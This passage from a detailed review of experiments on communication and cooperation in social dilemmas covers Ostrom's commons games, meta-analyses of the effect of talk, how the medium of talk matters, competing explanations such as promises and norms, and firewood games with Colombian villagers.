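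The other two groups averaged 56%, with a breach rate of 42%. The rules may not explain the whole difference, because the groups decided for themselves whether to adopt them. People who trust one another enough to agree on a penalty might also have kept a plain promise, and a group that cannot agree on rules probably has other troubles. All six groups were also more experienced than those in the earlier sessions, which makes the 93% hard to compare with the 85%. The safest conclusion is that experienced players can write an agreement with fines and keep it almost perfectly, but these results don't show whether they needed the fines.

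### A later test of fines and agreements

*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) tested punishment alone, talk with informal agreements alone, and the two together. Earlier experiments had shown that letting players punish one another raises cooperation, but they used public-goods games in which each token contributed has a constant value to the contributor and to the group. The group does best in such a game when everyone contributes everything, so anyone who gives less is visibly contributing too little. In a commons, the best total is somewhere in the middle, and players have to work out where. Cason and Gangadharan therefore used a game with curved payoffs, which they consider more realistic.

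Punishment did not raise cooperation or the yield from the resource, whether or not players could also make agreements. Agreements were significantly more effective, and punishment was unnecessary once players could talk.

This agrees with most of what Ostrom and colleagues found. In both studies, fines alone had little or no effect in a game with an intermediate optimum, while talk had a large effect. The studies disagree on whether fines add anything to talk. The 85% in the earlier study suggests that they do, but only before subtracting the cost of the fines. The 93% is better evidence for fines, but it comes from a handful of groups that wanted them.

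A game in which the resource regrows gave similar results. Players move a figure around a grid and gather units, which grow back only to the extent that some are left, according to the website Cognition and Culture. Ostrom and her colleagues compared costly fines with communication in six versions of this game. Groups that could talk did much better than groups that could not, while the power to fine did not improve the harvest.

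These findings need not mean that penalties are useless outside the laboratory. Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments but finds little support for it in ethnographic and historical records. He argues that the institutions communities build for themselves tend to avoid the cost of punishing by using cheaper mechanisms. On that view, scolding someone for free is closer to what villages do than paying to fine them.

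### What the designs leave open

The most favourable results come from small samples, with four groups (32 players) for the near-perfect yields with 10 tokens and six groups for the repeated-talk results with 25. Although those six groups could talk before every round, their average yield fell from 78.5% to 61.8% in the final five rounds, when it was no longer statistically distinguishable from the selfish equilibrium. Yields also came to differ much more between groups. The spread that Buckley and colleagues report implies that at least one group earned no more than about a quarter of the maximum in those rounds, less than selfish players earn without any talk.

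Players may have sensed that the session was nearly over and that they had little to lose by cheating. But the 10-token groups had the same reason to cheat, and they were at 100%. The difference may again be due to fragility, since two or three late breaches have little effect when players have 10 tokens but can ruin a round when they have 25.

In the regrowing game, groups kept much of their improvement after the talk stopped, so the players seem to have carried the agreement, or the habit, forward by themselves. The sessions with talk before every round could not be used to test whether the effect lasts, because the talk never stopped.

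The stakes were small. With 25 tokens, keeping to the group optimum instead of the equilibrium was worth about 12 cents a round to each player, or less than two dollars over 15 rounds. The most a player could gain from a breach was 31 cents. Most people will give up 31 cents to keep a promise to seven others they will face again in a few minutes, but the experiments cannot show how many would give up a season's income. The players were also university students who knew the payoff rule exactly. As Ostrom points out, people who use a real resource have to discover how it behaves while coping with weather, uneven growth and changing prices. Her groups only had to calculate the best harvest and agree on it.

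Talk in these sessions was also free, and someone else had arranged it. Ostrom and Walker (1991), in *Communication in a Commons*, instead made groups pay to talk. The cost made it harder for all three groups to agree on a plan or deal with players who had cheated, but each group still bought some discussion, and its earnings improved significantly. That is encouraging, though three groups are not many, and getting busy people into one room may cost far more than the experimenters charged.

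Later researchers have mostly used the version with 10 tokens, and talk works best in that version. Buckley and colleagues compared it with a different game that some of them had run earlier, with twelve players, 28 tokens each, and a chat window instead of face-to-face meetings. Groups that could chat began at 65% of the maximum, fell to 46% and ended at 39%, while groups that could not chat went from 38% to 27%. By the last five rounds, the chatting groups were not significantly different from the equilibrium prediction of 28%. The temptation to overuse relative to each player's endowment was close to that in the 10-token game, so in theory talk should have worked equally well.

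They offer three possible reasons for the difference. Twelve people may find it harder to cooperate than eight, and typed messages may bind people less than talking face to face. The third reason, their own suggestion, is that the number of options matters. A player with 10 tokens chooses among 11 possible harvests, and moving by one noticeably changes the payoff. A player with 28 tokens chooses among 29, and moving by one changes the payoff little, so it is harder to see what a small act of restraint achieves. They propose to test this by letting players in the 10-token game put in thirds of a token, and by giving players in the larger game fewer, bigger tokens, without changing anything else.

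## How large is the effect of talk, and does the medium matter?

Buckley and colleagues could not tell why groups of twelve who typed to each other did so much worse than groups of eight who met face to face, because the two games also differed in how many harvests a player could choose from. Researchers can separate such influences by pooling many experiments in a meta-analysis, to estimate the average size of an effect and look for conditions that make it larger or smaller. They can also keep the game fixed and change only how players communicate.

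### Pooling the experiments

Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analysed 35 years of published prisoner's dilemma experiments to find which conditions consistently changed people's choices. A model in which people care only about their own payoff usually failed to fit the results. It predicted the wrong direction for the effect of monetary stakes and did not account for the content of the instructions, which influenced choices. The model fit worst on the effect of language. Ostrom's summary of the analysis reports that face-to-face discussion raised the cooperation rate by more than 45 percentage points in games played once, and by about 40 points in repeated games with a discussion before each round.

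Percentage points are a natural measure when each player either cooperates or does not. Other experiments count tokens or points, so meta-analysts put the results on a common scale, usually a number called d. They calculate d by dividing the difference between the averages with and without talk by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their average. Suppose players who cannot talk give an average of 5 of their 10 tokens to a common fund, with a standard deviation of 3 tokens. If players who can talk give an average of 8, the difference is 3 tokens, or one standard deviation, so d is 1.

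In *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Balliet (2010) pooled 45 effect sizes and found a d of 1.01. The table applies his estimates to the imaginary players above. Its last column assumes that contributions follow a bell curve.

| Type of talk | d | Average gift if silent players give 5 tokens | Share of silent players who give less than the average talker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1.01 | 8.0 | 84% |
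| Face-to-face discussion | 1.21 | 8.6 | 89% |
| Written messages | 0.46 | 6.4 | 68% |

Balliet also found that talk helped more in larger groups than in smaller ones. This is weak evidence against the idea that twelve people were too many for Buckley's chatting groups. In repeated games, whether people talked before the game or during it made no statistically detectable difference.

Face-to-face talk thus had more than twice the effect of written messages, but these figures come from different experiments. The written-message experiments may also have used different games, different stakes or shorter exchanges, so the medium alone may not explain the gap.

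*Reward, punishment, and cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and van Lange, 2011) estimated a d of 0.70 for punishing people who do not cooperate and 0.51 for rewarding those who do. On these figures, talk has a larger effect than either. The measure makes punishment look better than it is, because it counts how much people cooperate but not the money they lose to fines.

### A larger analysis finds a smaller effect

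Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and cooperation*, covered six decades of research on prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games. They tested how nine features of a game affect cooperation, both by comparing average cooperation across 2,340 studies with 229,528 participants and by pooling the differences found within experiments that varied a feature. Communication and sanctions (rewards or punishments) raised cooperation most. Payment, taking turns and unequal positions had no reliable effect.

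Talk has a modest advantage in comparisons across studies. The estimates in the *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* imply that in a game where half of all choices would be cooperative without talk, about 63% would be cooperative with it, and about 61% with sanctions instead. Communication accounts for 3.6% of the variation in cooperation between studies, and sanctions account for 3.4%. The full main model accounts for only 12.5%, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

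Experiments that varied communication are better evidence because the people who talked and the people who did not were in the same study. Jin and colleagues found 191 such comparisons in 76 studies, with an average d of 0.46, less than half of Balliet's earlier figure. The average was also 0.46 for rewards, and it was 0.60 for punishment. Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only positive results, found no sign of it for communication.

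The effect also varies widely around the average. Jin and colleagues calculate that the effect in a new study would fall between −0.69 and 1.62 in 95 cases out of 100. If the effects follow a bell curve, talk would do nothing or do harm in roughly one study out of five. *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* reports one such failure, in an experiment where strangers could make public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication did not make play more efficient, and cooperation fell when people could publicly commit themselves to an action.

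Two conditions explain part of this spread. The first is how sharply the players' interests conflict. Jin and colleagues measure this with the K index, which is the amount each player gains if everybody cooperates instead of nobody, divided by the gap between the best and worst payoffs in the game. In Farrell and Rabin's joint project, K is (7 − 6)/(8 − 5), or 1/3. Talk helps more when K is lower, meaning the conflict is sharper. If cooperation starts at 50%, the model predicts that talk will raise it to 65% when K is 1/3 and to 60% when K is 2/3. The within-study comparisons show the same pattern.

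The effect also depends on whether everyone can reply. For a game with a K of 1/2, the estimates imply that two-way communication would raise cooperation from 50% to about 66%, while one-way messages would leave it at 50%. The estimate for one-way messages is imprecise, but it suggests why an average across both kinds would be smaller than the effect of face-to-face discussion. It would also be unwise to treat 0.46 as the effect of a real conversation.

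### The same game through different media

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1998) found that face-to-face discussion was more effective than e-mail in five-person prisoner's dilemmas. Brosig, Weimann and Ockenfels (2003) let groups confer for 15 minutes before a public-goods game. According to the summary of their results in *Facebook-to-Facebook* (Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk, 2015), groups that met by video conference did as well as groups that met in person, and both kinds of group contributed everything they had until the last few rounds. Groups that could only hear one another cooperated less, so seeing the others made a difference in this experiment.

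Bochet and colleagues found that players who used an anonymous chat room, where they could not see or hear each other, cooperated almost as much as players who met in person. Abatayo and colleagues add that the chat room players could talk only every third round, while those who met in person talked before every round.

Abatayo and her colleagues at the University of Hawaii suspected that young people had become so used to typing that meeting in person no longer had an advantage. They put 124 students, all with Facebook accounts, in groups of four and gave each student 10 tokens a round. A token was worth one point to its owner if kept, or half a point to each of the four members if put into the common fund. Contributing a token therefore lowered its owner's earnings by half a point but raised the group's total by one point. Each student earned 10 points if everyone kept all their tokens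 and 20 if everyone contributed them all.

The students played ten rounds, moved to new groups, had ten minutes to talk, and played ten more rounds with the people they had talked to. Some groups sat around a table. Others used a private Facebook group that showed their names and profile pictures. A third set used a chat window that identified people only by a number. Students in a control condition surfed the web for ten minutes instead of talking.

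| Condition | Groups | Average contribution before (out of 10) | Average contribution after (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | 6 | 3.69 | 3.63 |
| Face to face | 10 | 3.85 | 9.89 |
| Facebook | 8 | 3.49 | 9.14 |
| Anonymous chat | 7 | 4.97 | 9.22 |

All three media raised contributions to nearly the maximum, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Of the 25 groups that talked, 23 contributed fully until the second-to-last round, apart from occasional lapses. In nearly every group, members discussed the game and agreed that everyone should give all 10 tokens. One Facebook group never discussed the game and did not contribute fully, and one chat group agreed to give everything but did not.

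Those two groups account for most of the gap between typing and meeting in person. If the Facebook group that never discussed the game had contributed as little as the silent groups, that alone would lower a Facebook average of 9.89 to about 9.1. Typing may therefore make groups slightly more likely to fail to reach an agreement or to break one, without harming the groups that reach and keep one. Each typed condition had only seven or eight groups, so a difference of one failed group could easily be chance.

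The study also had little room to detect an advantage for face-to-face talk, because nobody could give more than 10 tokens and groups that talked by typing already averaged more than 9. A harder game might show a difference between the media. The participants were American university students, most of whom used Facebook every day, so the result may not hold for people who rarely type to one another.

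In a second experiment, Abatayo and colleagues counted the messages people exchanged before playing a trust game, in which one player sends money that triples on the way and the other decides how much to return. People talked in groups of four, and each was then paired with someone from their own group. Face-to-face groups exchanged about 121 messages on average, chat groups 76 and Facebook groups 35. In the Facebook groups, 70% of messages were about the game, compared with 56% face to face and 54% in the chat. Talk made senders send more by about the same amount in all three media, despite the difference in the number of messages. It did not change the share that the other player returned in any medium.

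### What a bare number leaves out

Bochet and colleagues also let some groups send one another only numbers by computer before deciding, and these messages had no net effect on contributions. Chat room messages were also typed and anonymous, but players who could write sentences gained nearly the whole benefit of face-to-face talk.

Players can state an intention by sending a number, but it is hard to reach an agreement this way. If a player in the token game sends a 4, it might mean "I will put in 4", "each of us should put in 4" or "please put in 4", and the others cannot ask which. The sender also cannot add a condition, such as "if the rest of you do the same". The best total does not divide evenly among the eight players, and they cannot easily settle who gets the larger share when they all send numbers at the same time. After someone breaks an agreement, players cannot use a number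 to complain or apologize.

Ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, though. In a public-goods game where the group does best if everyone gives everything, the meaning of a 10 is fairly clear, and four people who all send a 10 have nearly proposed and accepted the best plan. Yet sending numbers did not help. Something else about exchanging sentences seems to matter, and psychologists and economists have proposed several explanations, including the promises people make to each other.

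### From public-goods games to a commons

Almost all the evidence on media comes from public-goods games and prisoner's dilemmas. Jin and colleagues' comparison across studies excluded other games and any with nonlinear payoffs, so it would have left out the token game.

The finding that talk helps does carry over to shared-resource dilemmas. Hine (1990), in *The Commons Dilemma*, pooled experiments on limited shared resources. Ten of the eleven studies that tested communication found that it helped, and he counted the other as a null result. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.54. With equal numbers of people in the talking and silent conditions, that corresponds to a d of about 1.3, close to Balliet's figure for face-to-face discussion. The correlation was 0.65 (a d of about 1.7) in games where the resource regrew between rounds and 0.46 in games built like a prisoner's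 dilemma, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

Hine also looked at three experiments that described a dilemma to some people as contributing to a common fund and to others as taking from a shared pool. The description made almost no difference to how much they cooperated, with a correlation of 0.06. This comparison concerns only the wording, so it cannot show whether a game with a different payoff structure would give the same result.

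Some studies in Hine's review suggest that talk about a commons helps only when people also know the state of the resource. Jorgenson and Papciak (1981) found that communication improved a group's harvest only if its members received feedback on the resource. In a 1990 experiment by Bell and colleagues, feedback made no difference to groups that could not talk. Groups that could talk harvested more efficiently when they learned how much was left, unless they also learned what each member had taken in every round. A plan for harvesting a regrowing stock depends on the stock's size, so a group that doesn't know the size may have little to agree on. It is less clear why adding information about individual harvests would remove the benefit.

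The evidence that typing can match a meeting in person transfers less well to commons games. Rocco and Warglien (1996) ran Ostrom's token game with electronic messages and found them far less effective than face-to-face discussion. According to Abatayo and colleagues, most participants wrote over one another instead of reading and answering each other's messages. Buckley's groups of twelve, who did poorly despite their chat window, also played a commons game.

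Part of the reason may be that a commons requires a more complicated conversation. In the Hawaii game, one person can type "everyone put in 10", three others can type "ok", and the group has found the best plan and agreed to it. Players in the token game have to calculate the best total, agree on how to split it and deal with anyone who breaks the plan. That is hard to do in a chat window where several people write at once, and it gets harder as more people type.

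Experience with the medium is another possible reason. Rocco and Warglien's participants typed to one another in the mid-1990s, when few people did so every day, whereas the Hawaii students had grown up doing it. The simplest test would be to repeat the token game with present-day students in groups of eight, some meeting in person and others using a chat window. If unfamiliarity was the problem, the chatting groups should now come close to the 97% to 100% that Ostrom's groups earned with 10 tokens each. If the task itself is the difficulty, they should still fall well short, and a chat window that made people take turns should help.

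## Why does talk make people cooperate?

There are six main explanations for why people cooperate more after discussing a social dilemma. Each predicts something different about when talk should work.

| Explanation | What talk changes | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Group identity | People care more about the group's earnings | Any friendly conversation helps |
| Promises | Breaking an agreement feels wrong | People keep their word even when it does the group little good |
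| Social norm | People think of a rule that others follow and expect them to follow | A reminder helps even people who have promised nothing |
| Recognition | People learn which partners will cooperate | Beliefs about particular partners become more accurate |
| Understanding | People see that the group earns more if everyone cooperates | Those who understand the game best cooperate most |
| Expectations | People become more optimistic about the others | Cooperation rises only when optimism does |

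Recognition and optimism can help only if many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate when they think that others will.

Several explanations may be true at once. *The Group Discussion Effect* (Meleady, Hopthrow and Crisp, 2013) argues that discussion gives people a sense of belonging, that this makes them readier to agree on a plan, and that they then feel bound to follow it. Experimenters have tried to separate the explanations by allowing groups only one part of a conversation.

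### Talk that has nothing to do with the game

Meleady and colleagues summarise an experiment by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977) that compared four conditions. Without any discussion, 27% of people cooperated. Groups that discussed only an unrelated question reached 35%. Groups that discussed the dilemma reached 74%, and groups whose members also announced their intended choices reached 84%, though the difference between these last two was not significant. Dawes and colleagues took the results as support for an explanation based on group identity, arguing that people do not feel like a group until they have discussed their common problem. Meleady and colleagues are sceptical, because other experiments have made people favour their own group merely by sorting strangers into arbitrary categories.

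Bouas and Komorita (1996) measured group identity directly. They led people to feel that they shared a common fate, then had some groups discuss the dilemma and others an unrelated topic. People identified equally strongly with their group after either discussion, but those who had discussed the dilemma cooperated significantly more.

In both experiments, people knew about the game and had to avoid mentioning it, which may have made the conversation unnatural. Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, avoided this problem in 12 villages in northern Namibia. They put 216 villagers in groups of four and gave each person 10 coins to keep or put into a fund, which was doubled and split equally. A third of the groups talked about farming before they knew about the game. Another third discussed the game itself, and the rest did not talk. Everyone then played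 one round, privately sealing their coins in envelopes.

Villagers who did not talk gave 3.31 coins on average, those who talked about farming gave 4.14, and those who discussed the game gave 5.46. Talking about farming therefore produced 39% of the gain from discussing the game, although a simple comparison cannot rule out that this smaller gain was due to chance. Both kinds of talk helped most in groups without friends or relatives, and neither had a significant effect in groups of close friends and family. Talk seems to create some of the goodwill that people who are close already have.

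Mulford, Jackson and Svedsäter (2008), in *Encouraging cooperation*, found that arbitrary group labels had only a weak effect on cooperation. Cooperation also rose after people discussed an unrelated task that required coordination and had real consequences. The researchers attribute this rise to cooperative norms that people carried over into the dilemma.

### Loyalty to the group or to the plan

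Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes (1988) separated these motives by changing who would benefit. Each person could keep a sum of money or give it up for other people. Some thought about the choice believing that the money would go to their own group, and others believing that it would go to a different group. The experimenters then surprised some of them by switching the beneficiaries. *The Threshold-of-the-Room Effect* gives the percentage who gave in all eight conditions:

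| Where people first thought the money would go | Where it went | Without discussion | With discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | Own group | 37% | 79% |
| Own group | Other group | 30% | 59% |
| Other group | Own group | 45% | 32% |
| Other group | Other group | 20% | 30% |

Among people who had talked about helping one another, 59% still gave after learning that the money would go to strangers, compared with 30% of people who had not talked. Loyalty to their own group cannot easily explain that difference, since the group gained nothing. Nor can it explain why only 32% gave when they had expected to help strangers and then learned that the money would go to the people they had just talked to. These people had formed whatever bond discussion creates but had little reason to promise one another anything.

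Loyalty probably mattered a little. Among people who first expected to help their own group, switching the money to strangers cut giving by 20 points after a discussion and by only 7 points without one. According to Meleady and colleagues, Orbell and his co-authors accept that discussion produces a shared decision to cooperate, but believe that identity directly makes people act on it.

Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994) varied how much one contribution helped secure the public good. People who give out of concern for the group should give less when their contribution helps little, while people keeping a promise should give anyway. Discussion raised cooperation regardless of how much a contribution helped, and even when it helped little, cooperation was 30% higher with discussion than without. The effect persisted after the researchers controlled for how strongly people identified with their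 group.

In another experiment that Meleady and colleagues describe, Braver and Wilson (1986) told groups of nine that if three members gave up their money, each of the others would get a bonus. Every group decided to draw lots. Of the people who drew the losing lots, 71% paid, even though the choices were anonymous and they could only lose by paying.

### Guilt or obligation

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, proposed that people keep promises to avoid guilt. On this view, people feel guilty about letting others down, and feel guiltier the more they think others expected of them. A promise works because it raises those expectations. In their experiment, one player decided whether to rely on another, who could first send a written message. Players who promised to cooperate were more likely to do so, as were players who thought the other was counting on them.

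Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, saw that this evidence cannot show whether people keep a promise because it raised the listener's expectations or because they feel obliged to keep their word. He separated the two explanations by sometimes switching partners after they had exchanged messages, so that a player might face someone who had received a promise from somebody else. The player knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier messages, but the new partner did not know about the switch and so expected just as much. If people only wanted to avoid disappointing others, they would honour another person's promise as often as their own. They honoured their own more often, which suggests that giving one's word matters in itself.

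The Namibian results support the same conclusion. Hoenow and Pourviseh asked villagers to predict what the others would give, and paid them for correct predictions. Discussing the game raised what people gave but did not change the average prediction. In all three conditions, people gave less than they expected from the others, and discussion narrowed that gap. Hoenow and Pourviseh suggest that people hold themselves to a personal standard of keeping commitments, even if they doubt that the others will. But the researchers stayed out of earshot, so they do not know who promised what, and only 54% of the villagers who discussed the game said they had coordinated their decisions.

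### Understanding the game

Discussion also teaches people how the game works. In Namibia, 90% of the villagers who had discussed the game answered both test questions correctly, compared with 74% of those who had not. But people who fully understand a social dilemma also know that they earn more by keeping the money, and in every condition, people who got a question wrong gave more than those who got both right. Better understanding therefore cannot explain why discussion raised giving.

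Meleady and colleagues review work by Hopthrow and Abrams (2010) that gives understanding a different role. Hopthrow and Abrams formed some groups entirely from people who at first preferred not to cooperate. These groups usually reached cooperative decisions less often than groups of people who initially wanted to cooperate. The difference disappeared when the game made the advantage of mutual cooperation easy to demonstrate, so discussion could then lead a group to cooperate even if no member had initially preferred to.

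Understanding probably matters more in the token game than it did in Namibia, because token-game players have to find the best total before they can agree on it. The villagers in Namibia could do the best for their group simply by giving everything.

### Messages that nobody could answer

Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, argues that social norms explain the effect of talk better than group identity does. According to Hoenow and Pourviseh, she thinks the relevant norm is the one against breaking promises, rather than a general duty to cooperate. This may help explain why exchanging bare numbers does not raise cooperation, since a number sent through a computer may not feel like a promise to the sender. In a public-goods experiment by Wilson and Sell (1997), players who had to announce their intended contributions as numbers gave less than players who could not communicate.

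Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009), in *Leading by Words*, tested whether people need to exchange promises to cooperate. In Jena, Germany, they put students in groups of four and gave each student 25 tokens a round to keep or contribute to a common fund. One randomly chosen member could type a message to the other three, who could not reply. The sender could not reveal who they were, make threats or offer payments.

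Groups without messages contributed 57% of their tokens in the first round and 19% in the tenth. Groups whose sender could write once, before the first round, started at 90% and were still at 83% in the ninth. Letting the sender write before every round had no detectable further effect. In a version with only one round, where nobody could gain from building a reputation, messages raised the average contribution from 6.9 tokens to 14.6.

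Most senders proposed a specific contribution and stressed that everyone should make it. They rarely made promises, and the other three group members could not make any, so people can cooperate without promising to. Koukoumelis and colleagues suggest that the message may activate a norm of cooperation that people already hold, or may persuade conditional cooperators that the others will contribute. Their result is much stronger than Jin and colleagues' pooled estimate for one-way messages.

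Who sends the message may matter. Brosig and colleagues let some people listen to a discussion among outsiders without joining in, and Koukoumelis and colleagues cite that study for the view that listening to outsiders is unsuited to raising cooperation. The Jena senders, by contrast, had money at stake in the same fund as their listeners. Unlike an outsider giving advice, a group member who writes "let's all give 25" is proposing a plan that will also cost the sender money.

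### Recognising a partner who will cooperate

People who meet face to face can also judge whether to trust each other. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) tried to measure how much of the effect of talk comes from this. Pairs of students in Amsterdam played a prisoner's dilemma once. Each earned €8 if both cooperated and €4 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that person earned nothing and the other earned €12. In all four conditions, everyone knew they would meet their partner at some point, so worries about reputation were similar. The final sample was 276 people, after excluding pairs who broke the rules or were friends.

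| What players could do before choosing | Share who cooperated | Average estimate of the chance that the partner would cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (they met afterwards) | 21% | 38% |
| See each other in silence for 10 seconds | 24% | 37% |
| Talk for two minutes without making promises | 43% | 55% |
| Talk freely for two minutes | 77% | 70% |

Free conversation raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, while seeing the partner in silence made no detectable difference. Talking without promises raised cooperation 19 points above the silent meeting, and allowing promises added another 34. The ban on promises covered any statement that a player's choice could turn into a lie, including "I will cooperate", so it also ruled out stated intentions and agreements.

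He and colleagues do not attribute all 34 points to commitment, because a listener also learns something about the speaker from a promise. To separate the two effects, they plotted the share of participants who cooperated against participants' estimates of how likely their partner was to cooperate. The curves for the three conditions without promises were nearly the same. Almost no one cooperated if they thought their partner was very unlikely to, and almost everyone did if they thought it very likely.

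If talk only makes people more confident in their partner, it moves them along this curve. If it commits them, it raises the curve, because they cooperate more often at any given level of confidence. For each person who had talked freely, He and colleagues looked up how often equally confident people cooperated when they could not make promises. This gave an average predicted cooperation rate of 62.4%. The actual rate was 14.6 points higher, and they attribute this difference to commitment and the other 41.4 points, or 74% of the gap, to recognising the partner's type.

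That 74% includes much of the effect of promises. About 22 of the 41 points came from conditions where nobody could make a promise. The other 19 appeared only when players could promise to cooperate and believe each other's promises. Counted this way, 61% of the gap depended on players being able to state their intentions.

The calculation also assumes that beliefs cause choices. Players who met before choosing gave their final estimates after they had chosen, and nobody paid them for accuracy. Suppose a player promises to cooperate, keeps the promise out of obligation, and then puts the partner's chance of cooperating at 90% because "we both agreed". Almost everyone with an estimate that high cooperates anyway, so the method counts the player's choice as recognition. If many players did this, the 26% figure for commitment is too low.

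He and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could run the other way. They reply that players' estimates predicted what their partners did, which would not happen if players were only justifying their own choices. But among pairs who talked freely, the two partners' choices were correlated at 0.47, so players who assumed that their partner had done the same as them would often have been right. Among pairs who could not make promises, the correlation was only 0.15, which could be chance, and the estimates predicted the partner's choice only weakly. The Namibian villagers gave their predictions before choosing, and talk did not change the average prediction. They already knew one another, though, whereas the Amsterdam students had to judge strangers.

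Another result points towards commitment. A separate test by He and colleagues classified players as selfish or social by how they divided money between themselves and others. Selfish players cooperated much less than social ones if they had to choose before meeting their partner, but the gap shrank when players could talk freely. In those talks, 86% of selfish players and 74% of social players made a promise, so a promise did not identify the more generous type. Yet the selfish players kept their promises 84% of the time. They were no more optimistic about their partners than the social players were, so changed beliefs cannot explain why the gap shrank.

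Ismayilov and Potters (2014) give a reason to doubt that promises cause this behaviour. In their trust game, people tended to keep their promises even when they knew the other player had never received them. But people who could send only irrelevant messages were about as trustworthy, so Ismayilov and Potters conclude that trustworthy people are simply more likely to make promises. That cannot be the whole explanation in Amsterdam, where cooperation rose by 34 points when promises became possible.

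Commitment thus probably accounts for 26% to 61% of the gap, depending on how much beliefs drive choices. The abstract of the journal version of *The Sources of the Communication Gap* still attributes the largest part to recognising types and calls commitment "an important factor", but gives no percentages.

### When nobody can see who cheated

In the Amsterdam game, players could tell from their payment what their partner had done. In the standard token game, players can cheat without being caught, so explanations that depend on others finding out should work less well there.

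Kerr, Garst and colleagues (1997) tested whether people keep commitments because they fear disapproval. According to Meleady and colleagues, the experimenters told groups that a camera would record their discussion of a public-goods dilemma. In one condition, the experimenter came back with a ruined cassette, said the recorder had failed, and promised that nobody would ever learn who had chosen what. In the other, members expected the group to see everyone's choices. Cooperation was equally high in both conditions, so people seem to have kept their agreement because they felt bound by it, as Braver and Wilson's lottery losers did.

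The fear of censure may still help in the token game, because players can scold an unknown offender in front of the whole group. They could not do this in a one-round game, but an internal sense of obligation would still work there. Vanberg's experiment also supports obligation. A player who worries about harming a partner has less reason to feel guilty when the loss falls on seven people who cannot tell who caused it.

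Players can form an impression of who is trustworthy during the discussion, without seeing anyone's choices, but this becomes less useful as groups grow. In Amsterdam, 54 of the 61 people who made a promise cooperated, or about 89%. If seven other players each kept their word at that rate, independently, all seven would do so only about 43% of the time. A player who suspected one of them could not exclude that person from the group, and could respond only by taking more from the shared resource, which would hurt everyone. Anonymous chat rooms have also worked in public-goods games, which suggests that players do not need to see faces, though they may pick up clues from how people write.

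Optimism about what others will do can get people to start cooperating, but every breach gives them a reason to become less optimistic. In experiments by Ostrom and colleagues, agreements usually survived a breach, which fits a sense of obligation better than optimism. Group identity would also work when people are anonymous, but most of the experiments that isolated it found a small effect.

Obligation is therefore the best-supported explanation for anonymous groups, but it does not require a formal promise. In *The Path to Cooperative Action during Group Social Dilemmas*, Pavitt (2018) summarises his experiments with groups managing a simulated shared resource. Nearly all of them settled on a plan for roughly equal harvests and followed it. Members seldom said outright that they agreed, and more often accepted the plan by repeating or clarifying it. Groups also kept the resource going longer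 and earned more when their plan was specific, such as five points each per round, than when it was vague, such as taking "a small amount". A specific number lets members know when they are breaking the agreement.

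## Does talk work for people who live off a shared resource?

Most of the experiments described so far used students who met for an hour or two and played for a few dollars. Villagers who cut wood or fish together have often known one another for decades, and they remember old quarrels and favours. They may also have views about earlier official attempts to limit their harvest. Economists have therefore run commons games in forest and fishing communities to see whether talk still helps and how it compares with a rule imposed from outside.

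### A firewood game in Colombia

In the summer of 1998, a University of Massachusetts team ran such a game with 112 villagers in three parts of rural Colombia who already faced a similar dilemma (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999, *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*). In Encino, in the eastern Andes, residents cut firewood in the cloud forest and drink nearly untreated river water, which gets worse as the forest thins. In Nuquí, on the Pacific coast, they cut mangroves, which harms the fish they also depend on. Most participants had less than six years of schooling, so the experimenters read the instructions aloud and put a large payoff table on the wall.

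Players sat in groups of eight. In each round, everyone privately chose how many months, from 0 to 8, to spend collecting firewood, and earned a wage for the remaining months. Cutting wood paid the cutter, but the resulting erosion spoiled the water for all eight. If a player spent x months in the forest and the whole group spent X, the player earned, in points,

(4/16,810) × [1,372.8 − X²/2 + 97.2x − 1.6x² + 30(8 − x)]²

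The first two terms in the brackets stand for water quality, the next two for the value of the firewood and the last for wages. At the group optimum, each player spends one month in the forest and earns 645 points. In the Nash equilibrium, each spends six months there and earns 155. Unlike in the token game, wood does not become harder to get as others cut more, so all the damage comes through the water.

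Each point was worth one peso, and players earned an average of 7,884 pesos over about 20 rounds. That was slightly more than a day's minimum wage, so the money meant more to them than a few dollars do to most students.

Every group first played 8 to 11 rounds in silence. Nine groups could then turn their desks to face one another and talk for three minutes between rounds, but could not make threats or promise side payments. The other five groups still could not talk, but now had a quota of one month each. In every round, each player in these groups had a 1 in 16 chance of being audited, decided by a die and a draw from a hat, and an audited player lost 100 points for each month above the quota. The others saw who was audited but not the result.

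| | Last three silent rounds | First three rounds under the new rules | Last three rounds under the new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk: average months in the forest | 4.40 | 3.70 | 3.54 |
| Talk: average points per round | 369 | 455 | 470 |
| Quota: average months in the forest | 4.13 | 2.60 | 4.13 |
| Quota: average points per round | 403 | 537 | 366 |

At first the quota worked better than talk. Harvests dropped below two months in the first round after the experimenters announced it, then climbed back to their starting level. Talk had a smaller effect, but it lasted. The talking groups still stayed far from the optimum. They ended with 73% of the 645 points available, and their harvests remained much closer to those of the silent rounds than to one month each.

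One of the five quota groups averaged 641 points in its last three rounds, so its members must have kept to the quota almost perfectly. The other four averaged 296, down from 373 just before the quota began.

### Crowding out, or a fine too small to matter

Cardenas and his colleagues attribute the failure to crowding out, in which an outside rule can displace the restraint people would have shown without it. Earlier researchers had found something similar with payments. Swiss residents were about twice as willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes when nobody offered them compensation, and previous blood donors in Denver and Kansas City gave again more often when nobody offered them money. A quota might have the same effect by leading people to think about how to get around the government's rule instead of how their choices affect their neighbours' water.

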